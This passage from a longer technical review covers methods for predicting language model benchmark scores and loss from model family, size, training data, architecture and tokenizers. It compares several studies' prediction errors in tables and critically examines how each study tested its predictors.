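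A second model from the same family helps in these cases. When Maia Polo and colleagues included a family's two smallest models in the fit instead of one, Sloth's error fell from 7.6 to 3.2 points for Pythia and from 5.4 to 2.2 for the GPT-Neo group, although this left fewer models to predict. For DeepSeek Coder, however, the error rose from 9.5 to 11.4 points.

With two siblings, it is also possible to give each family its own slope. Doing so was a mistake in this test:

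| Predictor, two siblings in the fit | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, each family with its own intercept and slope | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Sloth without family intercepts | 6.8–6.9 | 4.9–5.0 |
| Size and tokens, family intercepts and shared slopes | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Sloth | 4.1–4.3 | 3.2–4.1 |

The most flexible predictor in the table had the largest errors, larger even than a predictor that ignored families. It missed GSM8K by 20 points on average and MATH Level 5 by almost 27. Small models score close to zero on these benchmarks, so two of their scores give almost no information about how steeply scores will rise with size. These averages aren't directly comparable with those for one sibling, because this predictor can only be tested on families with at least three models.

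More recent evidence supports this. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted ordinary curves to the scores of the smallest models in several families and used them to predict the scores of the largest. The median error was 21 points across GSM8K, the mathematics competition AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. All three are hard for small models, so this is close to a worst case for the method.

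Their solution was to make the test easier for the small models. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden, and varied how much the model could see. Even models that scored near zero on the original test then had scores that rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one surface to compute (or size) and help together, in which more help acts much like a larger model:

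score = max(F, L + (A − L) · sigmoid(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

In this formula, C is the logarithm of compute or size, and H is the amount of help. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and F is the floor at which scores stay until the model is good enough to make progress. Setting H to 0 and C to the large model's value gives that model's predicted score on the original test.

This method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. It requires running the small models many times on modified questions and having worked solutions to those questions. A buyer with only a table of published scores can't use it, and is better off using a larger model from the same family or slopes from other families.

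### Borrowing slopes to predict loss

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) also tested the idea of borrowing slopes, using loss, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected data on 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws of the form L(N, D). All five constants in the law often differed sharply between families, including the exponents that control how quickly loss falls. Taken alone, this suggests that it is wrong to assume families share slopes.

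To test whether borrowed constants would still give useful predictions, they then took the two constants that describe the effect of parameter count from an earlier study and fitted the other three to the new family. One model was sometimes enough, because they used its checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training. From checkpoints of a 1B model in the OLMo family, they predicted the 7B model's loss with an error under 1%.

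To judge such errors, Choshen and colleagues looked at which differences matter in practice. Training the same model again from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%, and they found no widely adopted change in model design that was based on an improvement of less than 4%. An error of about 4% is therefore the best anyone should expect. By comparison, assuming that the large model will be no better than the best smaller one gives an average error of 18%.

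By that standard, borrowing failed badly for Meta's OPT family. Predictions of the 175B model's loss were off by 37% when made from the 8.7B model, 25% from the 13B model and 15% from the 30B model. These percentages don't translate directly into benchmark points. Borrowing also failed for T5-Pile, which, unlike the others, uses one network to read the input and another to write the output.

Borrowing can work despite the differences between families because the constants do not vary independently. Three combinations of the five constants account for 99.5% of the variation between families. Families with a larger exponent for parameter count also tend to have a larger constant in front of that term, and the two partly cancel out. A borrowed pair can therefore have the wrong values and still give about the right loss over a moderate range of sizes. The OPT errors fit this explanation because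 they shrink as the known model gets closer to the target.

For anyone who can test more models from a family, Choshen and colleagues call five "a safe bet", and these can be small. Models close in size to the target generally help, but adding a larger one can make the prediction worse if its training went unusually well or badly, as happened with Pythia 2.8B in their data. They could not reliably identify such models by leaving out each one in turn to see which fit poorly. Their predictions were better when they used checkpoints from all but the earliest part of training instead of final losses alone. For some models, including OPT and Pythia, ignoring checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Public records of checkpoints are scarce, so this advice is mainly useful to developers.

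### Families with no tested member

Sloth's main limitation, according to Maia Polo and colleagues, is that it usually needs at least one tested model from the family. Without one, the family's intercept is unknown. Scores from the previous generation don't provide it, because Sloth treats generations such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 as separate families. A base model's score doesn't provide the intercept for the instruction-tuned version either.

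Giving every family the same intercept adds little error on a few benchmarks. In the joint fit to both leaderboards, Sloth with four skills and a common intercept has an error of 2.2 points on GPQA, the same as the three-skill version with family intercepts. On MATH Level 5, its error is 3.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the version with family intercepts and 4.8 for a single compute curve. On IFEval, knowing the family reduces the error from 8.1 points to 4.7.

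Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles. At a slope of 1, this gap equals 1.6 units of intercept, roughly the distance between the top and bottom rows of the first table. In the worked example, the central prediction for a 7B model from an unknown family would be 62.5%, with a range from 48% to 77%. About one model in five would fall outside that range. A single score from another model in the same family can narrow the range considerably, as long as that model is large enough to score well above the guessing level.

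## Can past results predict a new combination of family, size and task?

A predictor like Sloth works from scores on about a dozen benchmarks. When researchers have run many models on hundreds of tasks, there is much more evidence about any one missing score, including the same model's results on other tasks, results on this task from other models in its family, and other families' results on all of these tasks. Ye and colleagues used BIG-bench to test how well such records predict the score for a combination of family, size and task that is absent from the predictor's training data.

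The researchers collected 56,143 records, each giving a model's family, its parameter count, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, one, two, three or five) and the score. The records cover 51 models and 313 subtasks, which the researchers treated as separate tasks. They dropped tasks on which every model scored zero, and also tasks with fewer than 100 questions, because scores on small question sets are noisy.

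The models belong to six families, but three of these are versions of Google's BIG-G. Two of the three are the same dense models run with different amounts of randomness in their answers, and the third is a mixture-of-experts variant. The other families are Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. All six date from 2020 to mid-2022.

### Models as labels and models as sizes

The simplest of the seven predictors in the study adds a correction for the model and a correction for the task to the overall average μ:

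score = μ + b_model + b_task

If the average score is 30, a model usually scores 10 points above average, and scores on a task are usually 5 points below it, the prediction is 30 + 10 − 5 = 35. This formula gives the model the same 10-point advantage on every task, including tasks where all but the largest models fail.

Matrix factorisation, a method from film recommendation, adds a term for how well the model suits the task:

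score = μ + b_model + b_task + q_model · p_task

Here q and p are short lists of numbers that the method learns from the scores. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the first number in each list represented arithmetic, a model with a high first number would gain points on arithmetic tasks but few on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still used this kind of formula in 2026, with two numbers per list, to fill in missing benchmark scores.

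Two nearest-neighbour methods use similarity directly. One finds the models whose past scores are most like the target model's and averages their scores on the task. The other finds the tasks most similar to the target task and averages the target model's scores on them.

All four of these methods identify a model only by a label. Until they are fitted to scores, they treat PaLM 8B as no more similar to PaLM 62B than to Gopher 280B. They also treat a task with two worked examples and the same task with three as unrelated.

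The other three predictors receive size and the number of worked examples as numbers, along with the family, the exact model, the task and the metric. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts records by questions such as whether the model has more than 10 billion parameters. Boosted trees work in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The last predictor is a small neural network. All three can learn that scores on a task rise with size and apply this to a size with no record.

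The table gives the results when the test records are a random tenth of the data. Errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Predictor | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task corrections | 12.2 | 0.71 |
| Matrix factorisation | 9.9 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours, similar models | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, similar tasks | 7.0 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 5.5 | 0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 5.0 | 0.95 |
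| Neural network | 5.0 | 0.95 |

The two best predictors explain 95% of the variation in scores. For comparison, always guessing the overall average would give an RMSE of about 22.5 points, based on these figures.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the label-based methods do worse because they throw away the information in the parameter count. This is plausible, but the study did not test the network or the trees without size. The network and the trees also took the number of worked examples as a numeric input and can fit more complicated patterns, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size.

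### How the choice of test changes the result

In a random split, most test records have closely related records in the fitting data, so Ye and colleagues removed those related records step by step. The table uses their labels.

| Test | What the predictor has not seen | Network, RMSE | Network, R² | Boosted trees, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One record at random | 5.0 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| L2.1 | This model on this task, with any number of worked examples | 6.2 | 0.93 | 6.8 |
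| L2.2 | This family on this task, with this number of worked examples | 5.6 | 0.94 | 6.2 |
| L3 | This family on this task, at any size and with any number of worked examples | 7.4 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| L3 Composition | A whole group of families on a whole group of tasks | 8.4 | 0.86 | 10.7 |

L2.1 is closest to the company's question about a 70B model, since the predictor has scores for other sizes in the family on the same task. L2.1 is easier than the company's case, though, because the missing model may lie between two tested sizes and the predictor also has that model's scores on other tasks.

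The network does slightly better on L2.2, where its training data include the same model's results with more or fewer worked examples but no sibling's results in the same format. In these data, a model's own score in a slightly different format was apparently a better guide than its siblings' scores in the same format.

For the composition test, the researchers divided the families and the tasks into three groups each. They held out the results for one group of families on one group of tasks, and repeated this for all nine pairings. The network's error rose to 8.4 points, compared with 13.8 points for the simple formula with two corrections.

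However, the predictor's training data included the held-out families' results on roughly two thirds of the tasks, and the other families' results on the remaining third. If the three groups of families were equal in size, the training data also always included at least one version of BIG-G when another was held out. The test therefore matches the situation of a developer who runs a new family on most of a large benchmark and wants to estimate the rest. It doesn't show how well the method would work for a family with no results.

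An R² of 0.86 also overstates how useful the predictor is for choosing between models. It covers all tasks together, so predicting which tasks are easy and which are hard is enough to raise it. Ye and colleagues also measured the correlation between predicted and true scores within each task. For the network, it averaged 0.82 on the random split and 0.62 on the composition test. Their rank correlations imply that, if there are no ties, the network put about 81% of pairs of results on the same task in the right order on the random split and 71% on the composition test, compared with 50% for guessing.

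The researchers recommend the network for estimating scores and the tree methods for ranking. On the random split, boosted trees ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, although they made more large errors than the network.

### Larger models than any in the data

The tests above mainly involve interpolation. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues ran separate tests that held out every result of the largest GPT-3 model, every result of the largest PaLM model, and every result with three worked examples. They repeated each test in two easier versions to see how much a little information about the held-out records would help. The table gives the RMSE in points.

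| Held out | No held-out records available | A tenth used to choose the predictor's settings | A tenth used in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 13.1 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| Largest PaLM | 27.1 | 19.2 | 16.7 |

The predictor was accurate when going from two worked examples to three, with an R² of 0.93. For the largest PaLM, R² was only 0.15, barely better than guessing that model's average score for every task. PaLM has three sizes, the largest more than eight times the size of the next, and no other family in the records has a model as large. The largest GPT-3 is smaller than the largest Gopher, so the predictor had been trained on a larger model, which may be why its error for GPT-3 was half its error for PaLM.

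The middle column uses the same kind of fit as the first, but the researchers chose the predictor's settings differently. For PaLM, that change alone reduced the error by 8 points. The settings that worked best on familiar models were evidently not the best for a much larger one. Unlike a sigmoid curve, a general-purpose network also has no built-in rule for how scores should continue beyond the largest model in its training data.

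### Tasks and models that were hard to predict

Larger models were harder to predict even on the random split. The researchers sorted the models into four groups by size and fitted the network to 1,000 records from one group at a time. R² was lower for the groups with larger models, though it is only roughly comparable across groups.

Adding records from other families always improved the predictions. For Gopher, which has relatively few records, R² rose from 0.74 when the network learned only from Gopher's results to 0.87 when it learned from all six families. This is good evidence that results from one family can help predict another's.

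Emergent tasks, where scores rise abruptly at some model size, were only slightly harder to predict than others on the random split, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. One of them, a modified arithmetic task, was among the most predictable in the collection. The likely reason is that the jump already appeared in the fitting data, for another model family or another number of worked examples. Ye and colleagues expect that predicting a jump no model has yet shown will remain difficult if only a description of the task is available.

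When the family had no results on the task (L3), predictions were best if the records contained a close relative of the family or the task, such as another version of BIG-G or another subtask of the same BIG-bench task. Some of the worst predictions were too high, including predicted jumps on emergent tasks where none happened. The researchers found these cases by looking for very low R² values, which occur easily on tasks where the true scores hardly vary, so the examples don't show how common false jumps are.

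### Choosing which tasks to run

A developer who runs a new family on only some tasks should get better predictions by choosing those that reveal most about the rest. Ye and colleagues call such a set a "small-bench" and searched for sets of 4 to 42 tasks. The best of 5,000 random sets matched BBH, which has 24 tasks in their data, with only 8. Typical random sets matched it with 16, though BBH was never meant to represent the whole benchmark. The researchers also built varied sets by grouping tasks that the network treated as similar and taking one from the centre of each group, which worked well. Their data covered only six families, so the tasks they found may not suit newer models. *SimBA* (2025), a later study of representative subsets, found that prediction errors generally fall as the subset grows, but by less and less.

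### Adding descriptions of models and tasks

The BIG-bench records come from one project and cover about 70% of the possible combinations of model, task and number of worked examples. Scores published elsewhere are less complete. For *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues collected scores for 72 models on 29 tasks from papers, technical reports and leaderboards, and found scores for 56% of the model-task pairs. Sources typically differed by up to 10 points on the same pair. The researchers kept one score for each pair and preferred the leaderboard's when sources disagreed.

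Their predictor is a neural network that learns a list of numbers for each model and each task, as matrix factorisation does. It also receives 12 facts about the model, including its family, parameter count, training tokens, number of layers and context window (how much text it can process at once). Four more facts describe the ability the task tests, the group of tasks it belongs to, the answer format and the number of worked examples. The researchers entered zero for any missing fact about a model.

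| Predictor | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Neural network, labels only | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Neural network, labels and descriptions | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| Neural network, descriptions only | 8.6 | 13.2 |

Adding descriptions reduced the network's mean absolute error by about 12%. These figures come from holding out a random 5% of the known scores (about 58) and repeating this five times, so small differences between the rows may not mean much.

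Descriptions alone did nearly as well as labels, but this may not hold for models that nobody has tested. Twelve facts are often enough to identify a model, so in a random split the network could learn how well a particular model does from its other scores, even without its label.

A better test of the method for a new model is to hide all its scores. Zhang and colleagues did this for 12 models, mostly the largest in their families, and then repeated the test with two randomly chosen scores restored. These are some of the mean absolute errors:

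| Model | No scores known | Two scores known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 65B | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 17.6 | 25.9 |
| Falcon 180B | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Gopher 280B | 30.8 | 23.6 |

With no scores known, the average error over all 12 models was about 16 points, twice the error on the random split. The error was largest for Gopher 280B. The next largest Gopher in the data has 7.1 billion parameters, so the predictor had to extrapolate across a 39-fold difference in size. Knowing two scores reduced the mean squared error for eight models and increased it for four. Two scores can mislead if they are unusually good or bad for that model.

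Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a sigmoid fitted to the smaller models in the same family. When they had none of the large model's scores, the sigmoid had the lower mean squared error, although its predictions tended to cluster around 50%. Their method was more accurate only when they had two of the large model's scores.

Scores on new tasks were even harder to predict. When no model had been tested on the task, the RMSE was about 15 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 27 on BBH and 35 on the programming test HumanEval. Adding results from two models reduced the error to 9 points on BBH, but only to 28 on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reliable generalisation to new tasks, which seems too generous for errors this large.

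### Later tests on larger collections

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano et al., 2025) tested a version of this method on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, where many models are fine-tuned versions of other models or merges that combine the parameters of several. The correlation between predicted and true overall performance was 0.46 for 18 held-out models derived from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for 200 held-out models from across the leaderboard.

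The researchers had expected the method to work better on the more varied collection. They think it did worse because family dominated the predictions, so models from the same family received similar estimates. Family had also been among the most influential facts in the original study.

Their own method also uses data on which models each model derives from. It is a form of matrix factorisation that keeps a model's learned numbers close to those of its parent models, and it raised the two correlations to 0.72 and 0.58. However, the re-test gave the older method only three facts about each model: its architecture, its size and whether it was fine-tuned or merged. The Qwen derivatives all had the same architecture and size. The results therefore show that a coarse description can't distinguish between derivatives, but not how well all 12 facts would have worked.

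*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 1.62 million results from 47,000 models, including image and speech models. The metrics differ too much to compare raw scores, so the system ranks models on each dataset. It scores each model by adding a general rating, based on size and family, to an adjustment for the particular model, dataset, task and metric. During fitting, it sometimes hides a model's or dataset's identity so that the predictor has to learn from names and descriptions, which are also available for new models and datasets.

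Cai and colleagues evaluated the rankings with a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places. The system's correlation was 0.87 for missing combinations of known models and datasets. Plain matrix factorisation, which has no information about size or family, reached 0.84, so the descriptions added little there. The system's correlation was 0.75 on datasets with no results in the fitting data and 0.40 for newly released models. Ranking by parameter count alone gave correlations close to zero in all three tests, probably because the collection mixes so many kinds of model.

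## Do details of architecture and training data improve the prediction?

A family label only helps if someone has already tested a model from that family. Details of architecture and training data might help with a new family. For example, if models trained on a lot of code tend to do worse at everyday reasoning, a predictor could apply that pattern to a family nobody has tested. Liu and colleagues looked for such patterns in their catalogue of 92 base models.

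### The 92 models and their features

The catalogue covers models from 2019 to 2024 with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All are dense (not mixture-of-experts) decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that write text one token at a time, and all have published parameter and training token counts. Liu and colleagues included only models trained from scratch, which ruled out fine-tuned versions and merges. They trained five of the small models themselves, with different shares of code in the data.

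They recorded about 50 features. A dozen describe the architecture, such as the width of the network and the longest text it can process. Seven describe the training data: the number of tokens, the share in English, and the shares from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic papers.

The other features come from text that the model generates, which gives clues to training data that the developer hasn't released. A model trained mostly on web pages, for example, should mostly write text that resembles them. Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts, prompted only with the marker that opens a document. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort the texts into categories such as web text, code and books, and other software to measure properties such as sentence length and the number of question words.

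This method recovers some parts of the data mix better than others. For models trained on three open datasets, the correlation between a category's share of the generated text and its true share of the training data was 0.92 for web text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. Three datasets cover very few different mixes. The method also requires running the model to generate text, so these features are unavailable for a model that its developer has announced but not released.

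### How much the extra features reduce the error

For each benchmark, Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees, one of the two most accurate methods on the BIG-bench records. They began with size and tokens, then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the error most, until no other feature helped. They measured the error by three-fold cross-validation, dividing the models into three groups and predicting each group with trees fitted on the other two. They repeated the whole comparison with 50 random seeds.

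The table gives some of the mean absolute errors, in points. The log-linear fit is a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithms of size and tokens.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Log-linear fit | Trees on size and tokens | Trees with added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five worked examples | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| ARC | 13.23 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
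| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada (guessing a passage's last word) | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

On MMLU, the best predictor's error is 8.7 points lower than the median guess's. Using a straight line accounts for 3.9 of those points, replacing the line with trees for 4.4, and adding features for only 0.4. On GSM8K, the same three changes reduce the error by 4.6, 5.0 and 0.9 points. Size and tokens therefore account for more than 90% of the improvement on these two benchmarks, and about half of the improvement comes from fitting them more flexibly.

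Trees probably do so well here because, unlike a straight line, they can fit scores that stay near the floor for small models and rise for larger ones. A sigmoid could also fit this pattern, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The added features reduced the error by 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark, compared with trees that used only size and tokens. The improvement was smallest on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, and largest on Lambada, where the trees that used only size and tokens were hardly better than the line.

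Some of this improvement may be an artefact of how the features were chosen. The search kept only features that reduced the error, so the larger predictor was unlikely to do worse. Liu and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of models to choose the features, and with about 50 candidates and 92 models, a few will seem to help by chance. Their significance tests compare the two predictors over many random splits of the same 92 models, which rules out a lucky split but doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to other models.

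Changing the software affected the prediction error about as much as adding the features did. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis once with LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, the error with added features fell from 3.54 to 3.05 on MMLU and rose from 5.10 to 5.78 on GSM8K.

### Code, web text and architecture

To see which features mattered, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. Model size and the number of training tokens strongly influenced the predictions for every benchmark. The data mix, especially the share of code, was the next most influential.

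Models with more code in their training data did better on HumanEval, a programming test, and worse on ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and Lambada, which are all in ordinary English. Both differences became clear when code made up more than 20 to 25% of the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25% as a compromise. Models whose generated text looked more like web pages tended to do worse on TruthfulQA.

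These are correlations between models that differ in many other ways. Eleven of the 92 models belong to CodeGen, a Salesforce series built for programming, so the apparent effect of a high code share depends heavily on one developer's models. A high rate of question words predicted better scores on ARC and Winogrande, but that rate is typical of the Phi and SmolLM models, which were trained partly on synthetic teaching material, so the feature may only identify those two series.

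The researchers therefore trained new models with 460 million parameters, identical except for the data mix. Each run stopped at 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned length. Models this small get few answers right, so the main measure was their loss on the correct answers:

| Share of code | HumanEval | Lambada | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 |
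| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 |

Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% reduced the loss on programming by 13% and raised it on the two language tasks by less than 1%. This supports the direction of both effects and suggests that more code harms language tasks only slightly, at least early in training. The catalogue also suggested that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone, but these runs can't confirm that figure because the lowest share was 10%.

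The evidence on web text is weaker. As the share of web text rose from 30% to 90%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% to 28.0%. That is a difference of about seven answers out of 817, well within chance. Contrary to the prediction, the model with 50% web text had a slightly lower loss than the one with 30%.

Most architectural choices mattered little once the predictor included model size and the number of training tokens. Even these small effects could be exaggerated, because developers are more likely to release a new design when it does well, and noisy results are more likely to look impressive. Liu and colleagues corrected for the second problem with a standard method from medical and economic meta-analysis. They checked whether the least precise estimates were also the largest, then extrapolated to the effect expected from a perfectly precise estimate.

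After this correction, rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, was associated with a gain of 1.5 points in accuracy. The gain was 2.3 points for RMSNorm, a simplified way to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.3) for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some calculations. All three are typical of recent models, which also tend to have better data, so the true effects may be even smaller.

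A much larger data set gives a similar result. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divided the variation in more than 4,000 models' scores on the second Open LLM Leaderboard among its sources. The architecture named in the leaderboard's records accounted for about 4% of the variation, and the contributor who submitted the model for about 9%. Contributors differ in their data and training methods, among other things, and the leaderboard doesn't record most of these differences.

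### Siblings on both sides of the split

Roughly four in five of the 92 models have at least one close relative in the catalogue, so the models vary less than 92 unrelated ones would. Seventeen are Pythia models. Eight Pythia sizes appear twice, in versions that differ only in whether EleutherAI removed duplicate documents from the training text.

Liu and colleagues divide the models into three groups but do not describe keeping each family together. If the division is random, the data used for fitting includes, on average, 11 of the 16 other Pythia models when one is held out. If the held-out model has a twin of the same size, the twin has a two-in-three chance of being included too. The trees can then predict the held-out model's score largely from the scores of near-copies.

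Added features make this easier because a few of them together can identify a family. A tree that splits models by code share, text length and type of normalisation may isolate the CodeGen models in one group and learn how well they do, which has the same effect as a family intercept. Even the token count alone can identify a family, since developers often train every size in a series on the same amount of text, as Meta did with Llama 2.

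A comparison with Sloth suggests how much this could matter. Six of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks are the ones on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Averaged over these six, the trees had an error of 4.1 points with size and tokens and 3.5 with added features. On the same benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 5 points for predictors that used a tested sibling and 7 to 8 for those that ignored the family. The trees had no family label, yet their errors are similar to those of the predictors that used a sibling. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and Sloth was tested on the harder task of predicting large models from small ones. But for a completely new family, the trees' error could plausibly be closer to 7 points than to 3.5.

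The direct test is to hold out whole families. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) did this for a different kind of predictor, one that estimates a model's missing scores from its results on five benchmarks. In most of the score collections it used, predictions were worse for a held-out family than in ordinary cross-validation. The measured difference on MMLU is probably too small, since some fine-tuned models stayed in the fitting data because their names don't reveal their family. Hardy and colleagues warn of the same problem on public leaderboards, where treating related entries as independent makes any estimate look more precise than it is.

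### Larger models and exact data recipes

Boosted trees also fail on models beyond the range of the data they were fitted to. A tree sorts models into groups and gives everything in a group the same value, so a model with a trillion parameters gets about the same prediction as the largest model in that data. Liu and colleagues say they designed their predictor for interpolation, and only six of their 92 models have more than 50 billion parameters.

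*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared boosted trees with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on artificial examples to fill in tables of numbers. The data came from DataDecide, a public set of models that combines 25 data recipes with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. TabPFN used the records of the smaller models to predict average accuracy on ten benchmarks for the models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters. Its mean absolute error was 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 for boosted trees, although it still underestimated the best of the largest models.

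In this test, the error in predicted loss became nearly eight times as large when Li and Liu removed the data recipe's name from the records. The effect is much bigger than in the 92-model study, probably because models of the same size in DataDecide differ in little except their data. However, the predictor had results for every recipe at smaller sizes. A name alone can't help with a new recipe, and Li and Liu list unseen recipes as an open problem.

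Other details of training also help predict loss. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) predicts final loss from the full training configuration. Its error was 20 to 40% lower than that of a law based only on size and tokens, and it remained accurate on runs with up to ten times more compute than any in its data.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) estimates losses from the data mix and model size, then converts them into accuracy on 14 benchmarks. Fitting the law takes a separate training run for each mix, so it suits a developer planning a model better than a company choosing one.

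### Tokenizers

Outsiders can often examine a model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Researchers have proposed many measures of tokenizer quality, such as how few tokens it needs per word or whether it cuts words at meaningful points. If one of these measures predicted scores, it would be easy to add to any predictor.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested 29 such measures on 159 models in nine languages. The models come from three collections, each built to isolate the tokenizer's effect:

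| Collection | Models | Parameters | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | 14 | About 1 billion | Tokenizers borrowed from existing models, in five languages |
| *Tokenization Is More Than Compression* | 45 | 350 million | How the tokenizer builds its vocabulary and splits English text |
| VISTA, trained for this study | 100 | 130 or 350 million | Vocabulary size and type of tokenizer, in five languages |

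The tokenizer affected performance. Average scores in TokSuite differed by 4.5 points between the best and worst tokenizer, and scores on one benchmark differed by 46. But none of the 29 measures reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. The strongest correlation between any measure and performance across all tasks was 0.27. Adding one measure to a regression on model size raised R² by at most 0.015, and adding two raised it only slightly more.

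Almost every measure had a moderate positive correlation with scores on one task and a moderate negative correlation on another. The researchers' new measure, which checks whether tokens resemble natural units of language, had a correlation of −0.85 with average English performance in TokSuite. This correlation is strong but in the opposite direction from what they expected, and they found no consistent relationship in VISTA. Researchers who studied only one collection in one language could easily have reported a useful predictor.

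These models are small, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Many of them also scored near chance on some tasks, but leaving out those tasks didn't change the conclusion.

### Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the main difficulty is deciding which parameter count to use. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, a tenfold increase in parameters raised a model's general ability by 1.05 units, while being a mixture-of-experts model lowered it by 0.84. Since the leaderboard lists total parameters, these figures mean that a mixture-of-experts model performed like a dense model with about a sixth as many parameters. A predictor fitted to dense models would overestimate a mixture-of-experts model's score if given its total parameter count.

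Using active parameters instead only partly solves the problem. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) reports results for mixture-of-experts models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in loss, and active parameters alone only 64%. Sparsity is the number of experts (the sub-networks the model chooses between) divided by the number in use, and adding it raised these figures to 98% and 94%. According to the paper's fitted law, halving the number of experts in use raises the loss by 1.3%, which takes 27% more total parameters to offset. A predictor therefore needs both a parameter count and the sparsity. However, these results are for loss, not benchmark scores, and the models are far smaller than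 the ones people want to compare.

Hybrid models combine the transformer's attention, which looks directly at earlier tokens, with recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted loss laws to transformers, recurrent models and hybrids with 60 to 760 million parameters. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the hybrid had a smaller penalty for limited training data. A new architecture may therefore need only a new constant to predict loss, much as a new family needs only a new intercept in Sloth. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does not assume this and fits every constant, including the exponents, separately for each architecture.

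Predictions of benchmark scores transfer less easily between model families. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used DataDecide models to fit curves that convert loss into accuracy, then applied the curves to Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid. The errors were about four times as large as on new training runs like those used for fitting, even though the predictions used the models' true losses. Data, size and architecture changed together, so we can't tell from this test how much the hybrid design contributed to the errors.

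Hu and colleagues' own predictor, a neural network that also uses the loss on individual tokens, had a mean absolute error of 2.0 points over 66 tasks and all their tests, compared with 3.6 for the curves. But it needs the model's scores from the first 20% of training, which usually only the developer has.

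## How do developers predict a planned model from smaller ones?

To predict a planned model's score, a developer can train several small models with the same architecture and data mix, test them and extrapolate to the full size. The small models and the planned one then differ only in parameter count, number of training tokens and a few settings that depend on these, which avoids most of the differences in data and design found between released models. The main remaining difficulty is that models small enough to train cheaply may be too weak to show how a much larger one will score.

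### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, call such a set of small models a ladder. Theirs has four sizes, with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 models. The targets were two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, just under 1% of the compute for both targets together, or 3.2% of the compute for the 7B model alone.

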